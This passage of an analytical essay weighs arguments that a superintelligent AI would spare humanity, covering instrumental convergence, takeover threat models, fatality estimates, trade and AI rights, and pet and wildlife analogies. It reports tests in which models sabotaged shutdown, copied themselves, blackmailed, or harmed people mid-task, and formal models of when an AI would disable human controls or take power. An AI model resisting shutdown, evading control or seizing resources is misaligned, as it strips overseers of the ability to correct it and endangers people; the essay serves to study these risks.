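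In most real choices, though, each option opens some possibilities and closes others. An agent that is happy with nearly every outcome mainly wants the power to prevent the few terrible ones, while an agent that is disappointed by nearly every outcome wants the power to bring about the few excellent ones. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power could predict the choices of both agents.

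The ranking becomes clear again at the extreme, because an agent that can bring about any outcome could not do better with less power. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This counts against Son's reassurance, since an AI 10,000 times more intelligent than everyone around it would be such an agent. The argument from instrumental convergence is much weaker for a world of many well-matched AI systems that keep one another in check.

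### What language models do

Researchers have begun to test whether real AI systems pursue these means. In *Shutdown resistance in large language models* (2025), the nonprofit Palisade Research gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was going to shut down. Several leading models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown so that they could finish, even when instructed not to interfere. Google DeepMind researchers examined an earlier version of the test and found that the models they tried stopped sabotaging the shutdown when clearly instructed that allowing it took priority.

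The DeepMind result suggests that some of the sabotage came from confusion about which instruction mattered more. But LeCun's fourth line still does not hold. The models did not need an instinct for survival to resist shutdown, because they had a task and the shutdown was in the way.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, described a test in which a chatbot could copy itself to a new server, and concluded, "They want to survive like we do." Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) reports that the chatbot's instructions were to pursue its goal at all costs because nothing else mattered, and that the test material spelled out how it might copy itself. Asked whether the model had a survival instinct, Hinton fell back on Omohundro's argument that an intelligent enough agent that can create subgoals will realise it has to survive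 to achieve the goals people gave it.

Hinton's second statement is much easier to defend than his first. The test is some evidence that a model can work out that survival is useful. But telling a model that nothing else matters removes the kind of scruples that would stop Thorstad from robbing a bank, so the test is a poor guide to how a model would behave with ordinary instructions.

Anthropic's blackmail test, in which the AI faces shutdown, gives Thorstad some support because the company's newer models no longer resort to blackmail. The conduct of Claude Mythos 5 in the UK government's hacking tests is more worrying. It acted against real people to help finish its task, even though its survival was not at stake. Neither case comes close to an attempt to disempower humanity, but in both an AI harmed someone as a means to an end. An AI's lack of human instincts gives no reason to rule out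 that kind of harm.

### People as obstacles

An AI with more land and electricity than it could use might still have a reason to act against people, because they could switch it off, retrain it to want something else, or build a second superintelligence with different goals. Bostrom wrote in his 2014 book that even an AI that wanted only to calculate digits of pi would have a reason to eliminate potential threats, and that humans might be among them. *The Veto Variable* treats the human power to override an AI as a disadvantage to the AI, whatever its goal.

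Suppose an agent's project is worth 100 points to it if it finishes and nothing if people stop it. If it leaves people alone, there is a probability *q* that they will stop it. If it tries to disable their controls, there is a probability *f* that the attempt fails and they stop it for that reason. The agent expects 100(1 − *q*) points from leaving people alone and 100(1 − *f*) from acting against them. If it also has an aversion to disempowering people that is worth *h* points, it will act when

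100(*q* − *f*) > *h*.

This condition does not include the supply of land and electricity, so plenty of both would not remove the motive. A weak agent, for which *f* is high, has strong reason to behave well, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do once it could expect to succeed. For a highly capable agent, *f* might be close to zero, and safety would then depend on *h*, that is, on the agent's values.

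One reply draws on Son's goldfish comparison. Goldfish cannot switch off their owner, so if people were that helpless, *q* would also be close to zero and a superintelligence would have no reason to bother with them. This is a fair point, and it suggests that the danger would be greatest earlier, when an AI was strong enough to act and people could still switch it off. But people who could not switch off the first superintelligence might still be able to build a second, which could threaten the first.

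The threat of retraining matters only if an AI has a reason to keep its goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an AI to keep them, but Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals.

An AI might also have reasons not to harm people. Gallow points out that whether a plan to eliminate humanity succeeded could depend on how people responded, which would be hard to predict, and that a future without other agents might offer the AI fewer choices. An AI that relied on people to make its chips and run its power stations would also harm itself by harming them, at least until machines could do those jobs.

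One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings and are so meek that each would go along with anything the others suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza, but only because they want the same thing or will give way. If people want a working off switch and an AI wants to be sure of finishing its project, they can't both control whether the AI is switched off.

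An AI could take control from people without killing anybody, by taking over the chip factories, power stations and communications they would need to stop it and otherwise leaving them alone. It would have even less to do if governments had followed Son's advice to Lee and moved beyond controlling AI. Giving up control in advance would lower *q* and so weaken this motive for acting against people, much as handing over a wallet weakens a mugger's motive for violence. But people would then have no way to stop the AI if it had any other reason to harm them.

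## The argument that sparing humans would be cheap or profitable

A defender of the reassurances can accept that a superintelligence would want energy and materials and could take them from people, yet still expect it to leave people alone. One argument is that space holds so much of both that Earth would not be worth the trouble. Another is that people could make themselves useful enough that an AI would gain more by trading with them than by getting rid of them. Both arguments depend on quantities, and the main quantity in the first is easy to calculate.

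### The price of Earth's sunlight

Imagine a sphere with the Sun at its centre and Earth on its surface. If Earth is a distance *d* from the Sun, the sphere has an area of 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of area π*R*². The share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth is therefore

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = *R*² / 4*d*².

Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or one part in 2.2 billion, based on its radius of 6,371 kilometres and its distance from the Sun of about 149.6 million kilometres. The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and Earth receives 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar panels but left a gap for Earth would give up less than a billionth of the power. If it went on to use other stars, the fraction given up would be even smaller.

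Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and probably the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, does not think it would spare humans just because doing so would take few of its resources. In his essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he compares asking a superintelligence to leave Earth its sunlight to asking a man worth $170 billion for $77, which is about the same fraction of his fortune as Earth's share of the Sun's light. The man would never miss the money, but pointing that out rarely persuades a billionaire to hand it over, because he also needs a reason to.

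Yudkowsky made the same point more generally in a list of statements that he challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to deny. He wrote that a machine that wants paper clips does not have to hate anybody, but it could use their atoms, so "leaving you alive represents an opportunity cost". In his reply, Caplan (2016) agreed at least that AIs are not "automatically nice".

The size of space would be more comforting if an AI's wants could be fully satisfied, as some human wants can. A diver who runs out of oxygen will fight to reach the surface, but nobody on land hoards oxygen canisters. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss this in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI with many goals would have a use for everything else in the universe if just one of those goals could never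 be completely satisfied. Even an AI that only wanted to paint one car red could spend more energy making sure the car was red and defending it from anyone who might paint it blue. An AI also would not have to choose between Earth and the rest of space, because it could take both.

The red car example is a little strained, since a designer could presumably build a system that stopped at "almost certainly red", though the designer would have to do that deliberately.

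Protecting people from the AI's industry would probably be a greater burden on it than leaving them sunlight. That industry would start on Earth, where the mines, factories and power stations are, and the quickest way to expand into space might ruin the planet first. People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts of power. If machines doubled that figure every year, after about 13 years they would use as much power as Earth receives from the Sun, and their waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable before then. To keep people alive, the AI would have to grow more slowly, move its heavy industry off the planet sooner or build shelters.

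Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, thinks this delay would be the main thing an AI gave up by sparing humans. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he estimates that it would probably last less than a month and very likely less than a year. Most of the resources an AI could ever reach are far from Earth and would still be there a month later, so he thinks the AI would lose well under a billionth of the total by waiting.

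### Whether a little care would be enough

At such prices, an AI would hardly have to care about people at all in order to spare them. Suppose it values everything it could do with all its resources at 1, in proportion to the amount it uses, and human survival at *w*. If sparing people costs it a fraction *c* of its resources, it will spare them when

*w* > *c*.

For Earth's sunlight, *c* is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Slight care means giving human survival a very small but non-zero weight. An AI that gave human survival a weight of one millionth would still leave Earth its sunlight if *c* were two thousand times higher.

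The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has made this argument against Yudkowsky and Soares. The billionaire in Yudkowsky's comparison keeps his $77 because he has no interest in the person asking, but people do spend trivial sums on things they care about only slightly. A trillionth of what the world produces in a year is roughly $100, and people spend far more than that protecting wild animals they will never see. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has studied at length, and they care a little about creatures that have no power over them. Christiano finds it hard to see how anyone could be confident that an AI would care less than a trillionth as much about people as about everything else. But he still thinks an AI takeover could easily kill billions of people.

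Nobody in this dispute defends the simple argument from the size of space. If *w* is zero, even the smallest sacrifice exceeds it. Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* about an AI "truly indifferent" to humanity. Greenblatt agrees that such an AI would end up killing everyone if it held effectively all power. They disagree about how likely complete indifference is and whether slight care would help.

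Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI that cared a little about people mostly would not treat them well. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's website, they argue that it would have to care "in precisely the right way". They imagine an AI that somehow wants free people to get what they want, and devotes a billionth of the universe to this. It would still have to decide what counts as a person. If it counted all living things nearly equally, it might build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth. Or it might settle on what people wanted when it was trained, and govern humanity by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, however much people came to resent them.

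They add that an AI's goals would interfere with one another. Plenty of people want to preserve nature, but many of them would remove the mosquitoes that kill children if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly want to change some things about it first.

The nematode example shows that slight care can miss people altogether. But humanity survives in the other example, and in several more that Yudkowsky and Soares give. These are good arguments that people might hate the result, but much weaker arguments that everyone would die. Christiano also has a reasonable answer to some of them, which is that a helper will usually try something else if the people being helped hate it. An AI that had learned from human writing would know that "people" did not mean worms, but it might still not act on that knowledge, just as Claude Mythos 5 did not always act on its own correct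 judgements about harm.

Estimates of how likely AIs are to care slightly about humans are guesses, and they vary widely. Greenblatt thinks it about 85 per cent likely that AIs that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. His estimate includes the strange possibility that powerful beings elsewhere in the universe might care about humans and offer the AI something in return for preserving them. A reader who commented on his post shared many of his intuitions but could not go above 10 to 15 per cent, most of it from the possibility of such a trade. The reader put the chance of AIs acquiring slight care in training at about 1 per cent, because developers who could instil it would probably have prevented the takeover too. That seems too low, because alignment could succeed in giving an AI some concern for humans and still fail to keep it under control. But anyone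 relying on slight care is relying on it in a world where the developers' main safeguards have already failed.

### Three ways a takeover could kill people

If AIs cared slightly about people, that would mainly protect those who would otherwise be killed for being in the way. Greenblatt lists two other ways AIs that seized power might kill a large part of humanity. His estimates assume a takeover has happened, so they do not measure how likely one is.

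| Cause of death | Would slight care prevent it? | Chance that it causes extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI industry makes Earth uninhabitable | Usually | 15% |
| Killing people helps AIs to take or keep power | Rarely | 5%, if industry has not already done so |
| AIs actively want people dead or drastically altered | Rarely | about 4% |

Greenblatt rounds the total chance of extinction to 25 per cent. In the remaining 75 per cent of cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, so the expected share of humanity killed is

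0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.5.

Greenblatt calls these "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic. The exact figures matter less than the middle column of the table. Suppose an AI can choose between a bloodless takeover and one that begins with a pandemic. If its care for people is worth a billionth of what it hopes to gain, it will choose the pandemic whenever that raises its chance of success by more than one in a billion. An AI would lose little by leaving Earth its sunlight, but if it was not sure of winning, it could gain a great deal from a slightly safer route to power. He therefore expects weaker AIs to kill more people during a takeover than stronger ones, which would find it easier to win without killing.

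Slight care could fail to protect humans even from the first cause. An impatient AI might object to the delay. If it discounted the future by 3 per cent a year, it would lose about a quarter of 1 per cent of everything it valued by waiting a month, which is 2.5 million times a billionth. Several AIs might also be racing to expand, and any that slowed down to protect the oceans would lose. Or an AI might never get round to sparing humans. People and organisations are bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, and Greenblatt thinks it plausible, though unlikely, that an AI would be too. He puts the chance that reasons of this kind would defeat a small motive at about 20 per cent.

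The researcher John Clark Levin thinks that a takeover would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a collection of LessWrong posts, he argues that people would fight an AI whose factories were boiling the oceans, and would either beat it early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He also thinks societies tend to hold up under attack until hospitals, armies and power grids fail, after which deaths rise very quickly. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

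Levin puts the chance of extinction, or of only a tiny remnant surviving in zoo-like conditions, at 29 per cent. He gives 8 per cent to outcomes in which a superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and 63 per cent to outcomes in which it kills fewer than 1 per cent. Unlike Greenblatt's, these figures include futures in which no takeover happens. If one does, Levin expects about 89 per cent of people to die. That number comes out if nearly every takeover belongs to the first two groups and half of humanity dies in the second:

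(0.29 + 0.5 × 0.08) / (0.29 + 0.08) ≈ 0.89.

On that reading, he assigns almost no probability to a takeover that kills hardly anyone, the outcome that slight care is supposed to make possible.

Levin is probably right that resistance would matter. An AI might care just enough to keep Earth habitable, but not enough to put up with people blowing up its power stations. His airliner example is less convincing, because large disasters can stop partway. The Black Death killed somewhere between a third and a half of Europe's people. Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate so carefully. When AIs defy people today, he writes, they have usually lapsed into something more like hallucination or deliberate malice than a calm weighing of pros and cons. If so, people would not be safe just because sparing them would take few resources.

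Still, Levin and Greenblatt both think their disagreement should make little difference to what most people do. A head of government who learned that a takeover would kill half the population in expectation, rather than nine-tenths, would have no reason to do less to prevent one.

### Why trade might protect people

Trade would protect people more firmly than an AI's slight care for them, because an AI that did not care about them at all could still find them useful. A superintelligence might have reason to hire people even if it were better than them at everything. Economists call the reason comparative advantage: two parties can both gain from trade, even if one is better at producing everything, when each does the jobs for which it gives up less of other things than the other would.

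*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) illustrates this with a lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice is twice as fast, but half an hour of her time is worth $500, so she hires Betty.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* applies the idea to a person and an AI that make hamburgers and cat videos. It compares how many joules of energy each uses to make them.

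| | One hamburger | One cat video |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| AI | 5 | 20 |

The AI is two thousand times more efficient at hamburgers and five hundred times more efficient at videos. But for each video it makes, it gives up four hamburgers, while the person gives up only one. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two of the AI's hamburgers, the person gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. Both would gain at any exchange rate between one and four hamburgers per video.

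This result still holds when the AI becomes more intelligent. Salib and Goldstein cite the economist Noah Smith, who has argued that people could keep valuable work in a world of superhuman AI because the AI would have even more valuable things to do. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It could maintain its own servers better than any person could, but steering repair robots would use computing time that it could spend finding primes. It might prefer to have people do the repairs in exchange for something they value, perhaps the formula for a vaccine.

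### Where trade stops protecting people

The hamburger example leaves out the energy needed to keep the person alive. An adult eats roughly 8.4 million joules of food a day. Even if all of that energy went into making videos, at 10,000 joules each, the person would make 840 a day. The AI could make the same number using 16,800 joules. If it had to supply the food, it would use 500 joules for every joule it saved, even if it took all of the videos and gave nothing else in return.

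The economics is still correct. A person who already has food does better by trading with the AI than by refusing. But the theory does not explain how the person gets the food, or the land to grow it on, when an AI could make better use of both. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that no law of economics keeps the market wage above the cost of living. *Wages under superintelligence* describes one way wages could fall. If an AI can get more out of every machine than a human worker can, it will outbid people for the machines. Workers would then earn only what they could produce with their bare hands, even while the economy as a whole grew quickly.

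Something like this happened to horses after the tractor arrived. Suppose a horse could still do $8 worth of ploughing a day but cost $10 a day to feed and stable. It would still have a comparative advantage in the jobs it was least bad at, but the farmer would lose $2 a day by keeping it. A reader of *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* says, without giving a source, that the United States had around 20 million horses in 1912 and 4.5 million in 1959. The number has since recovered to more than 6 million, mostly because people enjoy riding. Some human jobs might last for a similar reason, because customers may still prefer human athletes, entertainers and companions. But there may not be enough such jobs for everyone who needs one, and the customers would need incomes too.

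Unlike horses, people own land and shares, and they can vote for governments that tax AI companies and support the unemployed. If these rights held, human wages could fall to nothing without anybody starving, because people could live on rent, dividends or benefits. They would then depend on the AI, or whoever controlled it, to keep respecting their property and obeying their laws.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* is mainly about that condition. In David Ricardo's original example, England needs 220 hours of work to make one unit each of cloth and wine, and Portugal needs only 170. Both are better off specialising and trading than working alone. The comparison makes sense only because each country could refuse to trade and go on living as before. The post changes the example so that the dictator of England conquers Portugal. He would still want each country to do the work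 it was relatively best at, but he would decide whether the Portuguese gained anything. Horses, likewise, never agreed to trade with their owners and could not have left if the terms were bad.

Yudkowsky's example is the European settlement of the Americas. Europeans could have grown richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans, but often thought they could grow richer still by taking their land. An AI comparing trade with seizure would similarly have to consider the value of people's labour, the value of their land, electricity and minerals, and how hard those resources would be to take.

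Dealing with people at all could also take up an AI's time and resources. One commenter on the post asks when it would make sense to let a toddler cook dinner with $77 of ingredients. The toddler's time is nearly free, but someone has to supervise and may have to cook the dinner again. For a sufficiently capable AI, human help might likewise be more trouble than it is worth.

### Whether law could make peace pay

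Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, accept most of these limits but think trade could still prevent a war between people and AIs. AIs are property, so a company can switch off or retrain any system with the wrong goals, which gives a capable one a reason to resist. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side then does best by attacking first. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. AIs and people could then trade, which would make both richer and give both a motive to continue. Salib and Goldstein argue that a promise not to switch an AI off would be less useful, because people would have a strong motive to break it as AIs improved.

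They add trade to the model with a simple repeated game. A successful surprise attack earns the attacker 5,000 points and the victim nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If neither attacks, the two sides trade and each earns 3 points a round. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each has 5,001 points, more than a successful attack would have earned.

This depends heavily on two simplifications. First, the model gives an attacker 5,000 points in total, however long the two sides have traded, as though an attack wiped out all its past earnings. If an AI could keep what it had earned, it would compare the 5,000 with the value of future trade only. Second, Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, and write that including it would generally just mean more rounds before peace became the better choice. But by the formula for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, trade that continues after each round with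 probability δ is worth 3 / (1 − δ) points in total, which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. If each round lasts a day, peace can still be the better choice for the AI when the risk of trade breaking down is nearly 20 per cent a year, but if each round lasts a year, a risk of 0.1 per cent is too high. Frequent trade between many people and many AIs would therefore help, but more rounds would not make peace the better choice for an AI that expected little future trade with people.

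War would destroy resources, which gives both sides another reason to bargain. Let *p* be the AI's chance of winning and *d* the share of all resources that the war would destroy. Fighting is then worth *p*(1 − *d*) to the AI and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to people, and each side should prefer any deal that gives it more than fighting would. The first row of the table is Salib and Goldstein's example, and the other rows apply the same formula to stronger AIs.

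| AI's chance of winning | Resources destroyed | Least the AI would accept | Least people would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% | 8% | 20% |
| 99% | 1% | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A peaceful deal exists in every row but the last, but what people can insist on shrinks quickly as the AI gets stronger. Salib and Goldstein accept that an all-powerful AI would have no reason to bargain. Whether people grant or refuse rights to AIs that don't need cooperation, they write, "We are dead either way." But they argue that an AI would have to be extraordinarily strong to reach that point, because it would need to win almost without risk and before people could destroy the resources it wanted. Their argument is plausible for the first AIs able to threaten humanity, but much less so for the system Son described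 to President Lee.

An AI's need for human labour would also depend on what it was short of. If it was short of chips, it could pay people to do work that would otherwise use up computing time, because people do not need chips to live. If it was short of energy, people would be using up what it wanted most. Salib and Goldstein write that its strong incentive would then be to seize the world's power supply "and let humans starve in the dark". They hope that a more capable AI would remove the shortage, for instance by inventing fusion power. But an AI that wanted ever more computing would keep needing more energy, so the shortage could return.

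There is evidence that trade encourages peace between groups of people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases the two sides were human, with similar abilities and needs, and neither could replace the other with machines.

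Rights could also backfire by letting an AI earn the money to become strong enough to attack. Salib and Goldstein answer that, without rights, an AI capable of threatening people would probably attack anyway, so trade would at worst postpone the conflict. This assumes that war is otherwise almost certain, which many people would dispute. Under the limits they propose, AIs would have no right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private. They would also have to obey laws against fraud and violence, and because they would own property, they could be fined for breaking them. All of this needs courts and police that can still enforce a judgement against an AI.

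### Survival without control

The two sides of the slight-care dispute agree much more about what a takeover that spared humans would mean. Greenblatt says that even if nobody died, humans would have lost their power and the future would probably be much worse than it could have been. Yudkowsky and Soares think that confining humanity to "a terrarium", with a millionth or a billionth of the universe, would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale, though they doubt that people would get even that. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that an AI with a large enough advantage could ensure humanity's survival using few of its resources, and let people flourish as far as the resources allotted to them allowed.

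The AI would decide the size of that allotment. If it left Earth its sunlight and took everything else, people would keep one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Eight billion people could live well on that, as they could now. But they could not get more, and they would keep what they had only as long as the AI allowed.

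## The argument that AI would keep humans as pets, wildlife or parents

If a superintelligence spared humanity, it would still have to treat people in some way, and industry leaders usually describe this by comparing it to something familiar. People would be its pets, its wildlife or something like its family. The comparisons share a form:

1. People look after certain weaker beings, such as dogs, gorillas and babies.
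2. Whatever makes them do so would also make a superintelligence look after people.
3. So a superintelligence will look after people.

An argument from analogy works only if the two cases share a cause. A drug that helps dogs will probably help wolves, because their bodies work the same way, but it might kill a cat. The first line above is true, though its examples are flattering. The second is much harder to defend, and the people who make these comparisons rarely defend it.

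### How a warning became a comfort

The best-known version of the pet comparison was a warning. In *Life* magazine, Darrach (1970) quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, on what might happen if computers ran a country's economy or nuclear defences. "Once the computers got control," Minsky said, "we might never get it back." People would survive only if the computers allowed it, he said, and "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

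The rest of the article leaves little doubt that Minsky was describing a catastrophe in which being kept as pets would be the lucky outcome. He feared that computers would design better computers in a spiral that "could get out of control". He thought a country could not simply unplug a machine that ran its economy, and he said he had repeatedly warned the Pentagon, which was paying for much of the research.

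Darrach attributed the line to Minsky, who may not have said it. According to Pamela McCorduck's history *Machines Who Think*, Minsky later said that the article had misquoted him on another point, a forecast that a machine would match average human intelligence within three to eight years.

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak was at first worried about how AI would treat people. Trusted Reviews' *Apple’s Steve Wozniak* reports that he wondered whether people would be gods, family pets or "ants that get stepped on", and decided to treat his own dog very well in the meantime. By June 2015 he was more optimistic. TIME's *Apple’s Co-founder* (2015) reports that he told a technology conference in Texas that AI would turn out "really good for humans", because machines that smart would "know they have to keep nature, and humans are part of nature". He also expected them to help people for having been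 the "gods originally". ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets* adds that he thought the machines would realise they needed us, and that he was now feeding his dog fillet steak and chicken every night, on the principle of "do unto others".

The steak is a kind gesture, but it shows the problem with comparing humans to pets. The dog eats well because Wozniak had an idea about robots, and it would have no way to object if he had a different one.

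Others kept using the comparison as a warning. TIME reports that Elon Musk told the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson that a superintelligence would treat people like "pet Labradors". Wozniak seems to have become less relaxed. Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI* reports that in October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the statement, counted almost 65,000 signatures by the end of the month. About six weeks after the statement's release, Masayoshi Son offered South Korea's president the pet comparison as a reason not to worry.

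### How people treat the animals they keep

Son's premise that people try to make their pets happy is largely true. The American Pet Products Association estimates that Americans spent about $150 billion on their pets in 2024, and many owners would give up a holiday to pay for a dog's operation. If an AI felt that way about people, people might be very comfortable.

But good owners also make decisions that few people would want anyone to make for them. Trevejo, Yang and Lund (2011) found that 64 per cent of the dogs and 82 per cent of the cats in the records of a large American chain of animal hospitals had been sterilised. Animals without owners do worse. The ASPCA, an animal welfare charity, estimated that American shelters put down about 920,000 dogs and cats in 2019. That was far fewer than the 2.6 million in 2011, but still about 2,500 a day.

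Most of the people responsible are not cruel. Vets sterilise cats so that fewer kittens starve, and shelters kill animals because they run out of space. The figures are relevant to Son's claim because they show what well-meaning keepers do when there are more animals than homes. An AI that was fond of humans but reasoned the same way might decide how many humans there should be, choose which ones could have children, and painlessly kill those it could not find homes for.

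People also change their pets through breeding. Over thousands of years, they turned wolves into dogs that suit people better, including bulldogs and pugs with faces so flat that many struggle to breathe. Owners often adore these dogs, which shows that people can love an animal and still prefer a version of it that is worse off.

Pets are also a small minority of the animals that people keep. Americans own about 90 million dogs and 74 million cats, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association, while their slaughterhouses kill more than 9 billion chickens a year, or over 50 for every dog or cat. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo calculated in 2018 that livestock make up about 60 per cent of all mammals on Earth by weight, humans 36 per cent and wild mammals 4 per cent. Pigs learn roughly as well as dogs, so intelligence does not explain which animals people keep as pets and which they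 farm.

Son's remark about protein helps somewhat here, because people keep pigs and chickens to eat them, and an AI would have no such use for people. The livestock figures are therefore poor evidence that an AI would farm humans, but they are better evidence against a general rule that stronger beings look after weaker ones. How people treat an animal depends mostly on what they want from it, so predicting how an AI would treat people requires knowing what it would want from them.

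### Musk's chimpanzees

Musk's version of the argument compares humans to wild animals. In an interview with Tucker Carlson in April 2023, he said that humanity could decide to hunt down and kill all the chimpanzees, but does not, because people are glad that chimpanzees exist. He was describing his plan for an AI that would try above all to understand the universe. He thought such an AI would be unlikely to wipe out people because they are an interesting part of the universe. When he launched his company xAI a few months later, he said his approach to safety was to make AI "maximally truth-seeking, maximally curious", according to the Chinook Observer's *Elon Musk reveals his greatest fear about artificial intelligence*.

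Musk does not offer this as a guarantee. Musk Wiki (2025), a site that collects his statements, quotes him telling the podcaster Joe Rogan in February 2025 that the outcome would be "either super awesome or super bad", with "Only 20 percent chance of annihilation". Calling the risk "only" 20 percent plays down a one-in-five chance that everybody dies.

Musk had earlier used the same comparison with apes to make the opposite point. In a 2018 Axios interview titled *Elon Musk*, he said that when one primate became much smarter than the rest, "it pushed all the other ones into a very small habitat". He said the others now live in zoos or in jungles so confined that they are "sort of like big cages", and called this "one possible outcome for us".

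Surveys of wild apes fit the 2018 description better than the 2023 one. The first two rows of the table come from studies led by Hjalmar Kühl (2017) and Maria Voigt (2018), and the third comes from censuses in the mountains where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo meet.

| Population | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Western chimpanzees | 1990–2014 | Fell by about 80 per cent |
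| Bornean orangutans | 1999–2015 | Fell by more than 100,000 |
| Mountain gorillas of the Virunga range | 1981–2016 | Rose from about 250 to 604 |

Musk is right that nobody set out to exterminate chimpanzees. But the number of western chimpanzees fell by four-fifths within 24 years as people cleared forests, hunted for meat and spread disease, though hardly any of those people had anything against the species. Musk's remark about hunting them all down, like Son's about protein, therefore rules out only the least likely way for a stronger species to destroy a weaker one.

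Mountain gorillas are a good example for Musk's argument, and the best one available. Their numbers more than doubled, and human interest had a lot to do with it. Tourists in Rwanda pay $1,500 for an hour with them, vets treat them in the wild, and more than 200 rangers have died protecting the national park on the Congolese side. People made these sacrifices for an animal that could do nothing for them in return. But the gorillas live in a patch of forest surrounded by farms, and they depend on armed guards and on visitors staying interested.

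An optimist can fairly object that poverty and a shortage of land cause much of the damage to wildlife, and that a superintelligence with the resources of the solar system would have neither problem. Protecting a species would take almost none of its resources, so slight care might be enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares allow for this in *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page on their book's website. They set aside the fact that conservation often loses to other goals, since better technology might make the choice unnecessary. They object to the kind of care that people give even when they have ample resources.

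### Why pandas do better than earwigs

Campaigners raise money for pandas, but hardly anyone noticed the giant earwig or the gastric-brooding frog, both now apparently extinct. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that most people want to keep the parts of nature that appeal to their other tastes, rather than to preserve nature purely for its own sake.

Biologists have some idea where those tastes come from. Konrad Lorenz suggested in 1943 that big eyes, round cheeks and a large head make adults want to look after babies, and pandas and puppies have all three. Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019) showed people pairs of photographs of different species and asked which they empathised with more. People tended to feel less empathy for animals whose ancestors had separated from ours longer ago, such as insects, than for closer relatives such as chimpanzees.

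Neither cause clearly applies to an AI. An AI has no babies, so evolution cannot have given it a fondness for round cheeks. A preference for relatives could work for or against people. If an AI favours whatever most resembles it, it might care about other AIs but no more about people than people care about insects. On the other hand, a language model learns from human writing, which makes people the closest thing it has to living relatives. That writing also includes a great deal about animals people care for. This gives some reason to hope that an AI would pick up human sympathies, but today's models can describe such sympathies without always acting on them.

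Even a machine that inherited the human wish to preserve nature might not preserve people as they are. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of screwworm flies, whose larvae eat living animals. A person who loved nature and had unlimited technology might keep the flies but would be tempted to redesign them to lay their eggs in plants. An AI might find some human states of mind as repellent as people find the screwworm, and breed humans without loneliness, or without music.

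This example is deliberately outlandish. The flies would presumably not have chosen the change, and although editing out loneliness sounds almost attractive, whether humans liked the change made to them would depend on the AI's taste.

### What a curious machine would want

Sasha Luccioni, an AI researcher, objected to Musk's plan, saying that models "can't be curious because they're not sentient", the Chinook Observer reports. But curiosity as a pattern of behaviour does not require feelings, and researchers have built it into machines for years. Looking at how they did so is a good way to test what Musk expects from curiosity.

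Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) trained programs to explore video games by rewarding them for surprise. In simplified form, the reward at each step was

*r* = ‖*ŝ* − *s*‖²

where *ŝ* is the agent's prediction of what it will observe next and *s* is what it does observe. If the prediction is perfect, the reward is zero. The agent therefore looks for places where its predictions fail, which takes it through new rooms and levels even if nobody awards it any points. As it learns to predict a room, the room stops paying and the agent moves on.

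The method works surprisingly well, but it has a well-known flaw, which is that unpredictable events can distract the agent. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel. The agent could not predict which picture would come next, so the television kept surprising it, and it took far longer to reach the goal.

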